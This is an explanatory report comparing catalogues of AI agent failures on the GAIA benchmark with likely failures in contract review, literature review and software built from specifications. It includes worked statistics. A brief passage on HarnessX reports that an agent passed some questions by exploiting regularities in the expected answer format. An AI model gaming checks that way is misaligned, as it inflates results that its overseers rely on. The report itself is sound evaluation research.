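# Do the failure patterns of AI agents on GAIA recur in legal work, literature review and software written from specifications?

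## AI agents, the GAIA benchmark and three kinds of professional work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a file reader or a code interpreter. Since 2023 researchers have tested agents on GAIA, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of questions with short answers. Several groups have also read the records of these attempts and listed the failures they found. Much of the work that people now give to agents is quite different from GAIA's questions, such as analysing contracts, reviewing scientific literature and writing software from specifications. Developers can reuse their tests and fixes from GAIA if the same failures recur in this work, but if other failures dominate, an agent that no longer has its GAIA failures may still be unfit for legal work.

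### Agents, harnesses and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it is called the harness, or "scaffold" in some papers. The harness gives the model instructions and tools, executes the tool calls that the model writes, returns the results, stores what the model will need later and stops the work when it reaches a limit. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trace is the step-by-step record of a run. The AI company Anthropic includes the model's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results in the trace.

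Here is an invented trace. The agent has a spreadsheet and the question "How many of these museums opened before 1900?"

1. The agent opens the spreadsheet with a file reader. It lists 40 museums, one of them without an opening year.
2. The agent searches the web for that museum and gets ten links.
3. It opens the museum's own page, which gives 1887 for the building and 1921 for the museum. The agent enters 1887.
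4. It runs a line of code that counts the years before 1900. The output is 18.
5. It submits "18". The right answer is 17.

The error is in step 3, but the final answer doesn't show that. A bad line of code or a row that the file reader skipped could have produced the same 18, so finding out why agents fail requires reading their traces.

### What GAIA asks and how it grades

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people, though often tedious. One of the easier questions asks for the enrolment count of a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who appears smaller, find that person's astronaut group,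 and work out which of its members who flew spent the least time in space. The correct answer, "White; 5876", gives that member's surname and minutes in space.

The three difficulty levels are based on how many steps and tools the human annotators needed. Level 1 questions take no more than five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 sets no limit on either. Many questions require web browsing. Others come with a spreadsheet, a PDF, an image or a sound recording, and some require code. On websites, the agent only has to click and read, not post comments or book meetings.

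Most of the work went into making sure each question had exactly one right answer. After one annotator wrote a question, two others answered it independently, and the team accepted it if all three agreed. They agreed on 68% of the questions as first written, and the team corrected or removed the rest. Annotators often named the source to use, because different versions of the same web page can give different answers.

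This care makes the answers easy to grade. Each is a number, a few words or a short comma-separated list, and a program compares it with the stored answer after removing differences in format. Mialon and colleagues call this a quasi exact match. They list as a limitation that the agent's trace does not affect the score, explaining that several paths can lead to the right answer and that they saw no simple way to grade them. An agent can therefore make mistakes along the way and still get the answer marked correct, and the catalogues of failures had to come from later work.

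### Scores in 2026

In the original tests, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with add-on tools answered 15%. The best agents have since passed the human figure. The top entry on GAIA's official leaderboard, dated 3 June 2026, is from the company CustomGPT.ai, with a score of 93.36%. Its announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), reports 281 of 301 questions correct and describes a harness that uses models from several developers. In mid-April, two systems were tied for first place at 92.36% on Steel.dev's *GAIA*, a page that collects published scores.

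Those figures come from the GAIA questions whose answers are private. Researchers who grade their own runs use the other 165 questions, whose answers are public, and their experimental agents score lower on these. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reported 81.21% overall and 65.38% at Level 3 in August. In October, *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reported 76.4% for its baseline agent and 74.6% for the strongest general-purpose agent on Princeton University's leaderboard.

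An agent with a search engine might find GAIA's public answers online. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial agent, therefore scanned every stored trace for the addresses of pages known to carry GAIA material. GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions as "no longer informative". Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* introduces a successor, arguing that GAIA's easiest levels have become too easy and the hardest are close to solved. In Gaia2, agents have to change things as well as read them, and some requests are ambiguous.

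The list of GAIA questions an agent fails can change from one run to the next even when its score stays steady. The commercial agent attempted the 53 public Level 1 questions four times and got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right, but even the two most similar passes had different outcomes on five questions.

An agent's performance on GAIA also depends on its harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on the public Level 1 and Level 2 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly in a plain loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% in a harness that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. Both figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault at the provider. The two harnesses also had different web tools, so the division of labour may not explain the whole 28-point gap. Still, a failure on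 GAIA reflects both the model and its harness, and some failures may disappear when only the harness changes.

### The vocabulary of failure

A failure mode is a named, recurring way in which runs go wrong. One example is misreading a tool's output, as happens in step 3 of the museum trace. A failure taxonomy is a set of defined failure modes that researchers use to label traces. For instance, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into three areas: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. Misread tool output falls under reasoning, and a missing access key falls under system execution.

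Researchers can build a taxonomy by open coding, in which they read traces, describe each failure freely, and only then group the descriptions. MAST, a taxonomy for multi-agent systems, was developed in much this way. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative data analysis with language models, describes MAST's categories as general patterns that the researchers drew from the traces they observed. A taxonomy built this way can only include failures that appeared in the traces.

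A single run often contains more than one error. Deshpande and colleagues annotated 148 traces from GAIA and a benchmark of software repairs, and found 841 errors, or 5.68 per trace. Not all of these can have decided the result, so it is useful to identify the critical failure, which is the first error in a run from which the agent does not recover. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked this step by hand in 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task. In the museum trace, the critical failure is step 3. If the agent had reread the page and corrected the year before counting, the error would not have been critical.

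Agents' errors can also be divided into process errors and content errors. A process error is a mistake in how the agent works, such as making a wrong tool call, misreading an output or stopping before the job is done. A content error is a mistake in what the agent says about the subject, such as applying a statute to a case it does not cover or reporting that a trial showed a benefit when it found none. A process error can cause a content error, as when the misread page left a false opening year in the table. Content errors can take more expertise to find. Mialon and colleagues note that GAIA questions rarely require expert knowledge, so a careful layperson can find most of the errors in a GAIA trace, but the same person could miss a misapplied statute in a legal memo even after reading it twice.

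Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades work or labels failures. Mialon and colleagues mention that these judges are biased towards whichever option comes first. Deshpande and colleagues point to poor robustness on long inputs, which is a problem here because traces are long.

Whoever does the labelling, two labellers ought to reach the same verdict on the same trace. The plain percentage of agreement overstates how well they do, since they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

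kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 failed runs into "process" and "content". They both choose "process" for 60 runs and "content" for 20, and they disagree on the other 20, ten in each direction. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them used "process" for 70 runs and "content" for 30, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each person finds three content errors among the 100 runs, with no overlap, they agree on 94% of the runs but kappa is slightly below zero.

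### Three professional tasks beside GAIA

The first example is legal document work. A client wants to buy a company and needs to know which of its 200 contracts the other party could end if the owner changes. The agent reads the contracts and writes a memo that lists every such clause and explains its effect under the law that governs the contract. It has to check whether a later amendment replaced the original clause, and give a court ruling more weight than a commentator's view of the same point. If the memo leaves out a contract with such a clause, the advice can be wrong even if everything in the memo is correct.

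In a literature review, the question might be whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 80. The agent searches databases, discards studies that do not meet the inclusion criteria, extracts the result of each remaining study and writes a synthesis with citations. It also has to weigh the studies, because a large randomised trial counts for more than a small study without a control group. A specialist can check any sentence against the paper it cites, but would find it much harder to notice a study that the agent never found, because the review does not mention it.

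Writing software from a specification starts with a document that sets out what the program must do, such as read a shop's orders and produce invoices with tax. The agent writes the program, and automated tests check it. The tests catch only the errors their author thought to test for. The document may not specify whether to round the tax on each item or on the whole invoice, and its writer may have assumed, without stating it, that one customer must not see another's address.

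The table compares these tasks with a GAIA question. "Rubric" in the second row means a list of separate criteria that a person or an LLM judge uses to grade a long piece of work.

| | GAIA question | Legal document work | Literature review | Software from a specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | A number, a few words or a short list | A memo or a marked-up document | A report with citations | A program, often in many files |
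| Who or what checks it | A program that compares it with a stored answer | A lawyer, or a judge with a rubric | A specialist, or a judge with a rubric | Automated tests, often a human reviewer too |
| Does completeness matter? | Only where the answer is a list or depends on a full count | Yes, one missed clause can change the advice | Yes, a missed study can shift the conclusion | Yes, the program must meet every requirement |
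| Do sources differ in authority? | Seldom an issue, as the question often names the source | Yes, by legal rank, date and jurisdiction | Yes, by study design and quality | Less so, though documents can conflict |
| Are requirements left unstated? | Rarely, as annotators worked to remove ambiguity | Often, such as the client's aims | Sometimes, such as what counts as relevant | Often, such as unusual inputs and security |

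Mialon and colleagues knew about the gap in the last two rows. They wrote that real users leave things out of their questions, and that a helpful assistant would cope by citing its sources or relying on the most reliable ones. They left both abilities for future work because both are difficult to grade factually.

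## Failure modes found in GAIA runs

Researchers who have catalogued agent failures on GAIA and similar search benchmarks since 2025 rank different failures first. This is partly because the agents changed over that time and partly because each team counted different things.

### The TRAIL taxonomy

TRAIL, the taxonomy that Deshpande and colleagues built at the evaluation company Patronus AI, has 20 categories in three branches. In the table below, an API is the channel a program uses to call an outside service.

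| Branch | Group | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hallucinations | Language-only (a statement with no grounding); tool-related (an invented tool output or ability) |
| Reasoning | Information processing | Poor information retrieval (looking for things irrelevant to the task); tool output misinterpretation |
| Reasoning | Decision making | Incorrect problem identification (misunderstanding the task or the current step); tool selection error |
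| Reasoning | Output generation | Formatting error (faulty code or badly structured output); instruction non-compliance (doing something other than the task) |
| System execution | Configuration | Tool definition issue (a tool that does not match its description); environment setup error (such as a missing access key) |
| System execution | API issues | Rate limiting; authentication error; service error; resource not found |
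| System execution | Resource management | Resource exhaustion (such as running out of memory); timeout |
| Planning and coordination | Context management | Context handling failure (forgetting or losing track of something important); resource abuse (calling a tool again and again) |
| Planning and coordination | Task management | Goal deviation; task orchestration error (poor coordination of subtasks or agents) |

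Deshpande and colleagues also asked LLM judges to apply the taxonomy. The judges' instructions include a fourth branch, "domain specific errors", which has a one-line definition and no categories. A misapplied statute and a misreported drug trial would both have to go in that branch.

Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance were the most common errors in the 148 annotated traces, making up 353 of 841, or 42%. Annotators rated about 44% of the errors in this group as low impact. System execution errors were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that a failed API can be catastrophic because an agent often can't recover from it.

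The four annotators were experienced in software engineering and in debugging logs. They worked only from the trace and did not check its contents against the web, so they could see when an agent contradicted a page it had just opened, but not when the page was wrong or when the agent had failed to open a better source.

One published example shows how an agent can skip a step without any visible fault. In the harness for the GAIA traces, a manager agent hands web searches to a search agent. The manager writes a short thought and then some code, which the harness executes. The code has to call the search agent to start a search.

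1. The manager's thought reads "I'll now call search_agent with this detailed task."
2. Its code stores a description of the task under the name `task`. The next line is `print(task)`.
3. The interpreter prints the description. The code is valid, so no error message comes back, but no search has taken place.

The annotators called this a tool selection error because the manager used the interpreter where it needed the search agent. One could also defend "formatting error", which covers faulty code, or "task orchestration error", since the manager failed to delegate. The counts for each category depend on many such choices.

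### GAIA and software repair in the same dataset

The software repairs in TRAIL come from SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in an existing open-source project. Deshpande and colleagues list 579 errors in 118 GAIA traces and 256 in 31 SWE-bench traces. (These add up to 835 errors in 149 traces, slightly different from the paper's headline totals.) The GAIA traces averaged 4.9 errors each and the SWE-bench traces 8.3, but the SWE-bench traces were about four times as long. Per recorded operation, such as a model call or tool call, the GAIA agents made 0.59 errors and the coding agent 0.25.

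Neither comparison isolates the effect of the task, because almost everything else differed too. On GAIA, OpenAI's o3-mini served as both manager and search agent. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone with a Python interpreter. Deshpande and colleagues also tried to provoke errors by adding limits on output length and instructions that forced exploration to the coding agent's prompt. In one of their examples, the agent prints a tool's entire output despite being told to print no more than 500 characters, an error that was possible only because the researchers had added that rule.

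A fair comparison would keep the model and harness fixed and change only the task. The proportions are also out of date, since both models are from early 2025. TRAIL's categories are still a useful list of errors to look for, but there is no reason to expect formatting errors and ignored instructions to make up 42% of a 2026 agent's errors.

### Steps that agents leave out

In July 2025 the company Atla published *Why Deep Research Agents Fail* (Sashank, 2025), a study of the same open-source harness, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, and found that a different kind of error was the most common. Atla sells tools for finding and fixing agents' errors, so it has an interest in showing that such errors are easy to classify and worth fixing. The team used text-only Level 1 questions from GAIA, of which the agent failed about 40%. They built a taxonomy from the traces by open coding. Annotators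 then went through the failed runs step by step, described each error and chose a category for it.

Planning errors were the most common, especially omitted tool calls, where the agent skips an action it needs. For example, an agent opens the right page but doesn't scroll down to the information. Reasoning errors, such as faulty logic and invented information, were the other main group. TRAIL has no category for an action that never happened, so an annotator would have to file the missing scroll under something else, perhaps as a hallucination if the agent then guessed the answer. The agents in the two studies may therefore have behaved in much the same way, even though the rankings differ.

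The annotators chose "other" for about 10% of their labels. Sashank concludes that the taxonomy covers the overwhelming majority of real failures. That is true of this agent on these questions, but a good fit is unsurprising because the team had refined the categories on traces from the same agent and benchmark.

Atla's categories from its earlier studies of a coding benchmark, DA-Code, and a customer-service benchmark, TAU-Bench, did not cover all the failures it found on GAIA. The categories for reasoning and tool use carried over, but Atla had to add new ones for planning errors and for "wrong information to agent", where one agent gives another false information. Sashank attributes the additions to GAIA's demands, but the harness seems at least as good an explanation. Agents can only misinform each other if the harness contains more than one of them, and annotators can only find fault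 with an explicit plan if the agent writes one. Misinformation between agents could therefore also occur in legal work if an agent delegates its searches, but not in a GAIA run with a single agent.

Atla's annotators also marked the terminal error, which is nearly the same as the critical failure in AgentRx. They usually chose the same step, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement similar to kappa that also works for more than two labellers.

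In a further experiment, people watched the agent work and could correct it after any step. The success rate rose from 58.6% to 78.6%, but it barely changed when language models did the watching. The post says the agent had failed these tasks ten times out of ten, which doesn't fit a starting rate of 58.6%, so the figures probably cover a wider set of tasks. Still, people without special expertise in the questions could apparently spot and correct many of the errors as they happened.

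### Sources that agents cannot reach or do not find

More recent models fail on GAIA for a more mundane reason, at least in the study by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*. HarnessX is a system in which a language model reads an agent's traces after each round of attempts and edits the harness to prevent the failures it finds. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, and worked on 103 GAIA questions from all three levels. Their failures fell into five clusters:

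| Cluster | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked source | 39% | A page comes back empty or incomplete, or times out |
| Reasoning | 33% | The agent combines facts wrongly, confuses similar entities, miscalculates or misreads a vague question |
| Figure or visual | 11% | The answer is in an image, map or diagram |
| Document or table parsing | 11% | The agent misreads the layout of a PDF or table, or overlooks a cell |
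| Scope ambiguity | 6% | The agent answers a related question that the wording also allows |

The paper describes the shares in one place as accumulated over the whole run and in another as covering the tasks still unsolved, so it is unclear whether the 39% includes failures that later edits repaired. It also reports no measure of how well two labellers would agree on the clusters.

In the paper's Sonnet 4.6 run, every attempt to fetch a Wikipedia article returned zero characters because the fetching tool opened the site in a browser and the page failed to load. This happened on a question about the stations of a railway line and three times in a row on one about the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. In round 10, HarnessX added a tool that requests an article's plain text from Wikipedia's own API, which returned 10,529 characters for the railway line. The share of questions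 solved in at least one of two attempts rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, the largest gain of any round in that run. Not all of the gain was real, because the system's review of the traces found that the agent had passed some of the newly solved questions by exploiting regularities in the format of the expected answers.

A stronger model would have received the same empty page, so this is a failure of the harness. It tops the list here, although system execution errors were rare in TRAIL. The two results are compatible because Deshpande and colleagues counted every error in a trace, whereas the HarnessX clusters describe why questions went unsolved. Broken tools also account for a larger share of a model's failures when it makes fewer small mistakes.

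Fixes for one GAIA question did not always work on others. When GPT-5.4 used a single harness for all 103 questions, its score started at 73.8%, never rose above that, and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds of edits to the harness. When HarnessX kept several versions of the harness and sent each question to the one with the best record, the score reached 87.4%. All these scores are on the questions used to tune the system. Even so, the drop to 49.5% suggests that fixes made for GAIA may not carry over to legal work, since some did not carry over to other GAIA questions.

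Chen and colleagues also ran the system on SWE-bench Verified, with the same three models. Incomplete fixes made up 62% of the failures. In these, the agent edited the right part of the program but covered only one of the places that needed a change. Another 19% were wrong diagnoses, and a small remainder were mechanical problems, such as making no edit or running out of budget. HarnessX never added or changed a tool on SWE-bench, because no group of failures there came from retrieval. This comparison is cleaner than TRAIL's, since the models and the method of analysis stayed the same. However, each benchmark got its own cluster names, so a "wrong diagnosis" in a program and a "reasoning" failure on a GAIA question could be the same kind of mistake.

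Sometimes the right source is available and the agent never goes to it. In Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, this was the largest class of failure. Their taxonomy is sometimes useful for thinking about GAIA, but they built it from a different benchmark, WebAggregatorQA, precisely so that they could use GAIA for testing later. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 90 of its tasks and failed about half. Two annotators compared each failed run with a human solution and noted every point where the agent had gone wrong. They ended up with 555 error points, or about 12 per failed run, in five classes with 13 subclasses:

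- Finding sources came first, mostly through consulting the wrong evidence or relying on generic searches.
- Reasoning errors came next and included premature conclusions, misinterpretations and overconfident or invented claims.
- Errors in understanding and dividing up the problem included misread instructions and drifting away from the goal.
- Action errors were failures in operating a page, wrong formats, and treating one kind of material as another.
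- Some runs simply reached the maximum number of steps, often after an early mistake had sent the agent down a long unproductive path.

The ranking partly reflects the method. The written instructions told annotators to compare the agent with the human and listed "finding sources" first among the things to focus on. An agent that took a different but reasonable route through the web could also appear to have consulted the wrong evidence. On average, only 63% of one annotator's error points overlapped with the other's. The final list kept points that only one of them had noted, so if their lists were about equally long, roughly half of the 555 points were noted by only one annotator.

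Wan and colleagues turned the taxonomy into a checking system and tested it on GAIA. A language model compares a summary of the agent's trace with the list of known failures and writes up to three questions about the weak points. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge then accepts the result or sends the first agent back with advice. On the public GAIA questions, accuracy rose from about 52% to 59% after ten rounds. At best, the gain was 12 points on questions that need web browsing and under 3 points on the rest. A list of failures from one search benchmark was thus of some use on another, mainly on the tasks most like its own. How much the list itself contributed is uncertain, because the experiments removed the whole question-writing step, never the list alone.

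### Common errors and damaging errors

Error counts are a poor guide to which errors make a run fail. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had enough traces to compare how often errors occur with how they affect the outcome. They took 465 questions from GAIA's public set and two other search benchmarks, XBench and BrowseComp (which asks for information that is extremely hard to find). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted every question in two harnesses, MiroFlow and OAgent, for a total of 2,790 runs.

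The team cut each trace into spans, stretches of work with a single local purpose such as checking one source. Two language models proposed the spans that contained errors, and human experts confirmed, rejected or added to the proposals. A span counted as an error only if the agent introduced, relied on or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected its path to the answer. A failed search or a tentative guess did not count. Each error then got one of 18 labels:

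| Family | Faults |
|---|---|
| Constraint handling | Misreading a condition in the question; not checking it; relaxing it; giving the answer in the wrong format |
| Search and retrieval | Drifting from the goal; considering the wrong set of candidates; writing a poor query |
| Evidence grounding | Not verifying a source; misusing a source; committing to an unsupported claim |
| Entity mapping | Confusing two entities; attaching a fact to the wrong entity; losing or mixing up remembered context |
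| Information processing | Extracting data wrongly; miscalculating; combining figures wrongly |
| Process control | Clinging to an early idea; managing the course of the work badly |

One published case is a question that asks for the total number of points in a snooker match, identified by conditions on the winner, the loser and the referee. The agent calls the final of the 2021 UK Championship a strong candidate and settles on it before checking those conditions. The loser must have turned professional within a certain period. The agent finds that one of the players, Zhao Xintong, turned professional in 2016 and accepts this as proof, even though Zhao won the match. It never looks for another match, and fails the question. The critical failure was that the agent stopped considering other matches, several steps before the more obvious error about Zhao.

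At least one error span appeared in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. The most common type of error was the evidence gap, where the agent asserts something its sources don't establish. Runs with evidence gaps were less likely to fail than runs with any of four rarer errors: missed checks, the wrong set of candidates, clinging to an early idea, and misreading a condition. These are associations, and a difficult question could cause both the error and the failure. But they agree with TRAIL's impact ratings, in which many of the most frequent errors had little impact.

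The evidence gaps may be harmless on GAIA because an agent that guesses correctly without support still gets full marks. In a literature review, the same gap would be a defect, since readers need to be able to trace a claim to a study. Whether an error makes a run fail may therefore depend on the form of the output, even if the agent behaves in exactly the same way.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often errors occurred at each stage of work. Only 2.9% of the spans spent searching contained an error, compared with 60.5% of those in which the agent decided between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer. This seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' finding that most errors concern sources, but much of the conflict comes from how each paper defined an error. Wan and colleagues counted a visit to the wrong source as an error immediately, while Wang and colleagues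 counted an error only once the agent committed itself to what it had found, which happens when it decides and when it answers.

The mix of errors also varied by benchmark, model and harness. In all three benchmarks, the first error in a run most often concerned evidence or the conditions in the question, but GAIA had noticeably more processing errors, which happen after the agent has collected its information. GPT-5 made relatively more evidence errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made relatively more errors with conditions. OAgent had more evidence errors than MiroFlow. A different mix in legal work would therefore mean little unless the same model and harness had also been run on GAIA.

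### The failure modes to test

The five studies differ in their benchmarks and in what they count:

| Study | Benchmarks behind the catalogue | What it counts | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | GAIA and SWE-bench Lite | Every error in a trace | Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance |
| Sashank | GAIA, text-only Level 1 | Errors at each step of failed runs | Planning errors, especially omitted tool calls |
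| Chen and colleagues | GAIA, with separate clusters for SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks | Causes of failure on each benchmark | Blocked sources (GAIA) |
| Wan and colleagues | WebAggregatorQA | Departures from a human solution in failed runs | Finding sources |
| Wang and colleagues | GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp | Spans that commit to a mistaken or unsupported judgment | Evidence gaps |

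Because of these differences, the shares cannot be averaged into one GAIA profile. The failure modes themselves overlap a good deal, and most of them can be reduced to eight. They are process errors, and only an unsupported claim comes close to being a content error. The later sections look for these eight in legal work, literature review and software:

1. Blocked source: a tool returns nothing or only part of what the agent needs.
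2. Wrong source: the agent searches too generally, or relies on a weak source when a better one is available.
3. Omitted step: the agent skips an action or a check that the task requires, sometimes after announcing it.
4. Misread evidence: the agent has the right page, table or tool output and takes the wrong thing from it.
5. Unsupported claim: the agent states something that its evidence does not establish.
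6. Missed requirement: the agent misreads, forgets or relaxes a condition of the task, including the format of the output.
7. Premature commitment: the agent settles on an answer early and stops considering alternatives.
8. Lost thread: the agent drifts from the goal, forgets earlier findings or repeats itself until it runs out of steps.

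## What it means for a failure pattern to generalise

If a study reports that the eight failure modes from GAIA also occur in contract review, the finding could mean that every failure there fits one of the eight labels, or that the labels occur in similar proportions. A developer would probably also hope that fixes made for GAIA work on contracts, and that errors which did little harm on GAIA do little harm there. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence.

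| Claim | What it asserts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The categories built on GAIA fit the failures in the new domain | Label the new failures, and count those that fit no category or fit one only by force |
| Failure mix | The failures fall into the categories in similar shares | Measure the distance between the two sets of shares |
| Cause and remedy | Failures with the same label have the same cause and respond to the same fix | Apply the GAIA fix in the new domain and run the tasks again |
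| Cost | A failure does as much harm in the new domain as on GAIA | Find out what it costs the people who rely on the work |

### Measuring the difference between two failure mixes

A standard measure for comparing two sets of shares is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of GAIA failures in category i, and qᵢ is the share of failures in the new domain in the same category. D is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. Take 100 invented failures from each domain:

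| Failure mode | GAIA | Contract review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked source | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Misread evidence | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Missed requirement | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Unsupported claim | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The differences add up to 60 failures, or 0.60 as a share, so D is 0.30. The formula halves the sum because it counts each surplus failure twice, once in the category that has too many and once in the category that has too few. A distance of 0.30 means that 30 of the 100 contract failures would have to change category to match the GAIA mix.

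Small samples inflate D. If two teams each drew 40 failures from the same pool of eight equally common modes, D would average about 0.24 by chance. The two sets of shares must also be calculated in the same way. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, allows several labels for one failed run and reports each category's share of all labels. Barke and colleagues give each failed run one label, for its critical failure. The distance between those two sets of shares would partly reflect the difference in counting rules.

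### Each claim can hold without the others

In the contract example, all 200 failures have a label, so coverage is perfect, but the mixes differ. The table also omits remedies and costs.

The mix can match even when coverage is poor. Suppose that only 50 of the 100 contract failures fit a GAIA category, and the analysts set the rest aside. Those 50 could have the same shares as on GAIA, which would give a distance of zero. If the analysts counted the other 50 as a separate category, the distance would be 0.50.

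The same remedy can work in two fields even if the fault causes a different share of the failures in each and costs more in one. Suppose a file reader drops the last row of every table. One repair will fix the errors in both GAIA spreadsheets and lists of contracts, even if the fault causes a third of the failures on GAIA and one in a hundred in contract review, where a missing row could be far more expensive.

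Failures with different causes can also have the same consequence for the user. If a run ends with no output, the user has to try again, whether a website blocked the agent or the agent ran out of memory on a large archive.

There is little evidence on whether remedies carry over from one field to another. *CritICL* (2026) tests a method that gives a language model written critiques of failed attempts. On mathematics problems, the average score was 59.7 with critiques from mathematics and 58.4 with critiques from GPQA, a set of science questions. The paper suggests that failures such as skipping a logical step occur in both fields, while correcting a misapplied formula requires critiques from the same field.

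Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), whose group had earlier built MAST, ran a similar test with agents in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. They used failure taxonomies to guide automatic redesigns of an agent system. On 40 science and engineering questions, the system scored 37.8% with a taxonomy made from the same benchmark and 33.3% with one from competitive programming, a gap of only about two questions. In another experiment, they used taxonomies to pick the best of five attempts at command-line tasks, and taxonomies from the wrong domain did about as well as the right one. They explain that the selection program could ignore unhelpful categories and rely on general features of the traces.

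The harm a failure does can change even when the agent's behaviour does not. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organisations. In more than 2,500 runs, they found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They point out that an unchecked claim from a cooperating agent is usually just a mistake, but one from an opposing agent in a negotiation may be a deliberate strategy.

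### A misread date on GAIA and in a legal deadline

Suppose an agent must use a spreadsheet of deliveries to answer a GAIA question about how many days passed between an order and its arrival. The spreadsheet gives the order date as 04/03/2023, which is 4 March in the British format it uses. The agent reads it as 3 April and submits the wrong number.

Now suppose a law firm asks an agent for the last day on which a client can sue over an industrial illness. The limitation period, the time allowed for starting a claim, is three years from the day the client learned the cause of the illness. A doctor's letter gives that day as 04/03/2023, meaning 4 March. The agent makes the same mistake, reads the date as 3 April and puts the deadline in early April 2026 instead of early March. If the firm files in the last week of March, the client loses the claim.

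"Misread evidence" covers both errors, and so does Barke and colleagues' category for misinterpreted tool output, which they define as incorrect reasoning about what a tool returned. The remedy also generalises, since a file reader that writes out the month in words would prevent both errors. The consequences are very different. In the legal case they depend on the direction of the error, because a deadline set a month too early would only have made the firm hurry, whereas a wrong answer on GAIA scores zero in either direction. Two errors can't show anything about the failure mix.

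The case becomes harder if the legal agent reads every date correctly but starts counting from the wrong one. The client's file also records the day the client left the factory, and the agent counts three years from then. One could still call this misread evidence under Barke and colleagues' definition, because the agent reasoned wrongly about a document it had opened. But writing out the month would not help, because the agent needs to know which event starts the period. This is therefore a content error, whereas swapping the day and the month was a process error.

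Some taxonomies would put the swapped month and the wrong starting event in different categories. *SGR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, reserves one category for misreading a value or label on the correct page. Its audit of 176 traces separates this from answers that tie correct values to the wrong criterion. Cemri and colleagues sort failures by remedy, calling a failure "system-level" if repairing the harness would fix it and "domain-specific" if the agent needs knowledge of the task. By that rule, the swapped month is a system-level failure and the wrong starting event is a domain-specific one, since avoiding it takes legal knowledge.

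### Broad labels cover more and tell less

A taxonomy with the single category "error" would cover every failure in every domain and make any two failure mixes identical, but it would be useless to a developer. To a lesser degree, broader labels in real taxonomies also make failure mixes look more alike while being less useful to developers.

In a legal memo, "hallucination" could refer to a court ruling that does not exist, a real ruling that does not support the point, or a correct statement without a source. A developer would need to look up the ruling in a database to catch the first, compare its text with the memo to catch the second, and require a citation for each statement to catch the third. Barke and colleagues' category "invention of new information" is broader still, since it includes leaving out relevant information without justification. A memo that cites an invented ruling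 and a memo that omits an important contract could therefore get the same label, but looking up the cited rulings would only catch the first problem.

Broad labels also make failure mixes look more alike. In the contract example, suppose the analysts merge "blocked source" and "missed requirement" into "incomplete work". The new category has 60 failures on GAIA and 55 in contract review, and D falls from 0.30 to 0.05 with no change in the agents' failures. Merging two categories never raises D. It lowers D when one category is more common on GAIA and the other is more common in contract review, because the differences partly or fully cancel. Otherwise D stays the same. A study with broad labels is therefore likely to find both high coverage and similar mixes.

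Cemri and colleagues measured this effect by having language models generate failure taxonomies from traces in six domains. These included competitive programming, command-line work and an economic simulation, but not law or literature review. They compared the taxonomies by Jaccard similarity, the number of categories two taxonomies share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.14, about what two taxonomies of 20 categories would have if they shared five. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers reduced each taxonomy to a fixed set of broad failures, such as looping and format violations. The procedure reserves one branch for domain-specific failures, which makes some difference between domains inevitable.

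Broad categories also take fewer traces to find than detailed ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. Samples of 50 runs covered all the broad and narrower categories, but only 80.8% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 runs covered 95.4% of the detailed labels. Misread tool output was among the last labels to appear. Researchers who correctly conclude from a few dozen traces that no new categories are appearing may therefore still lack the detailed labels they need to choose a fix.

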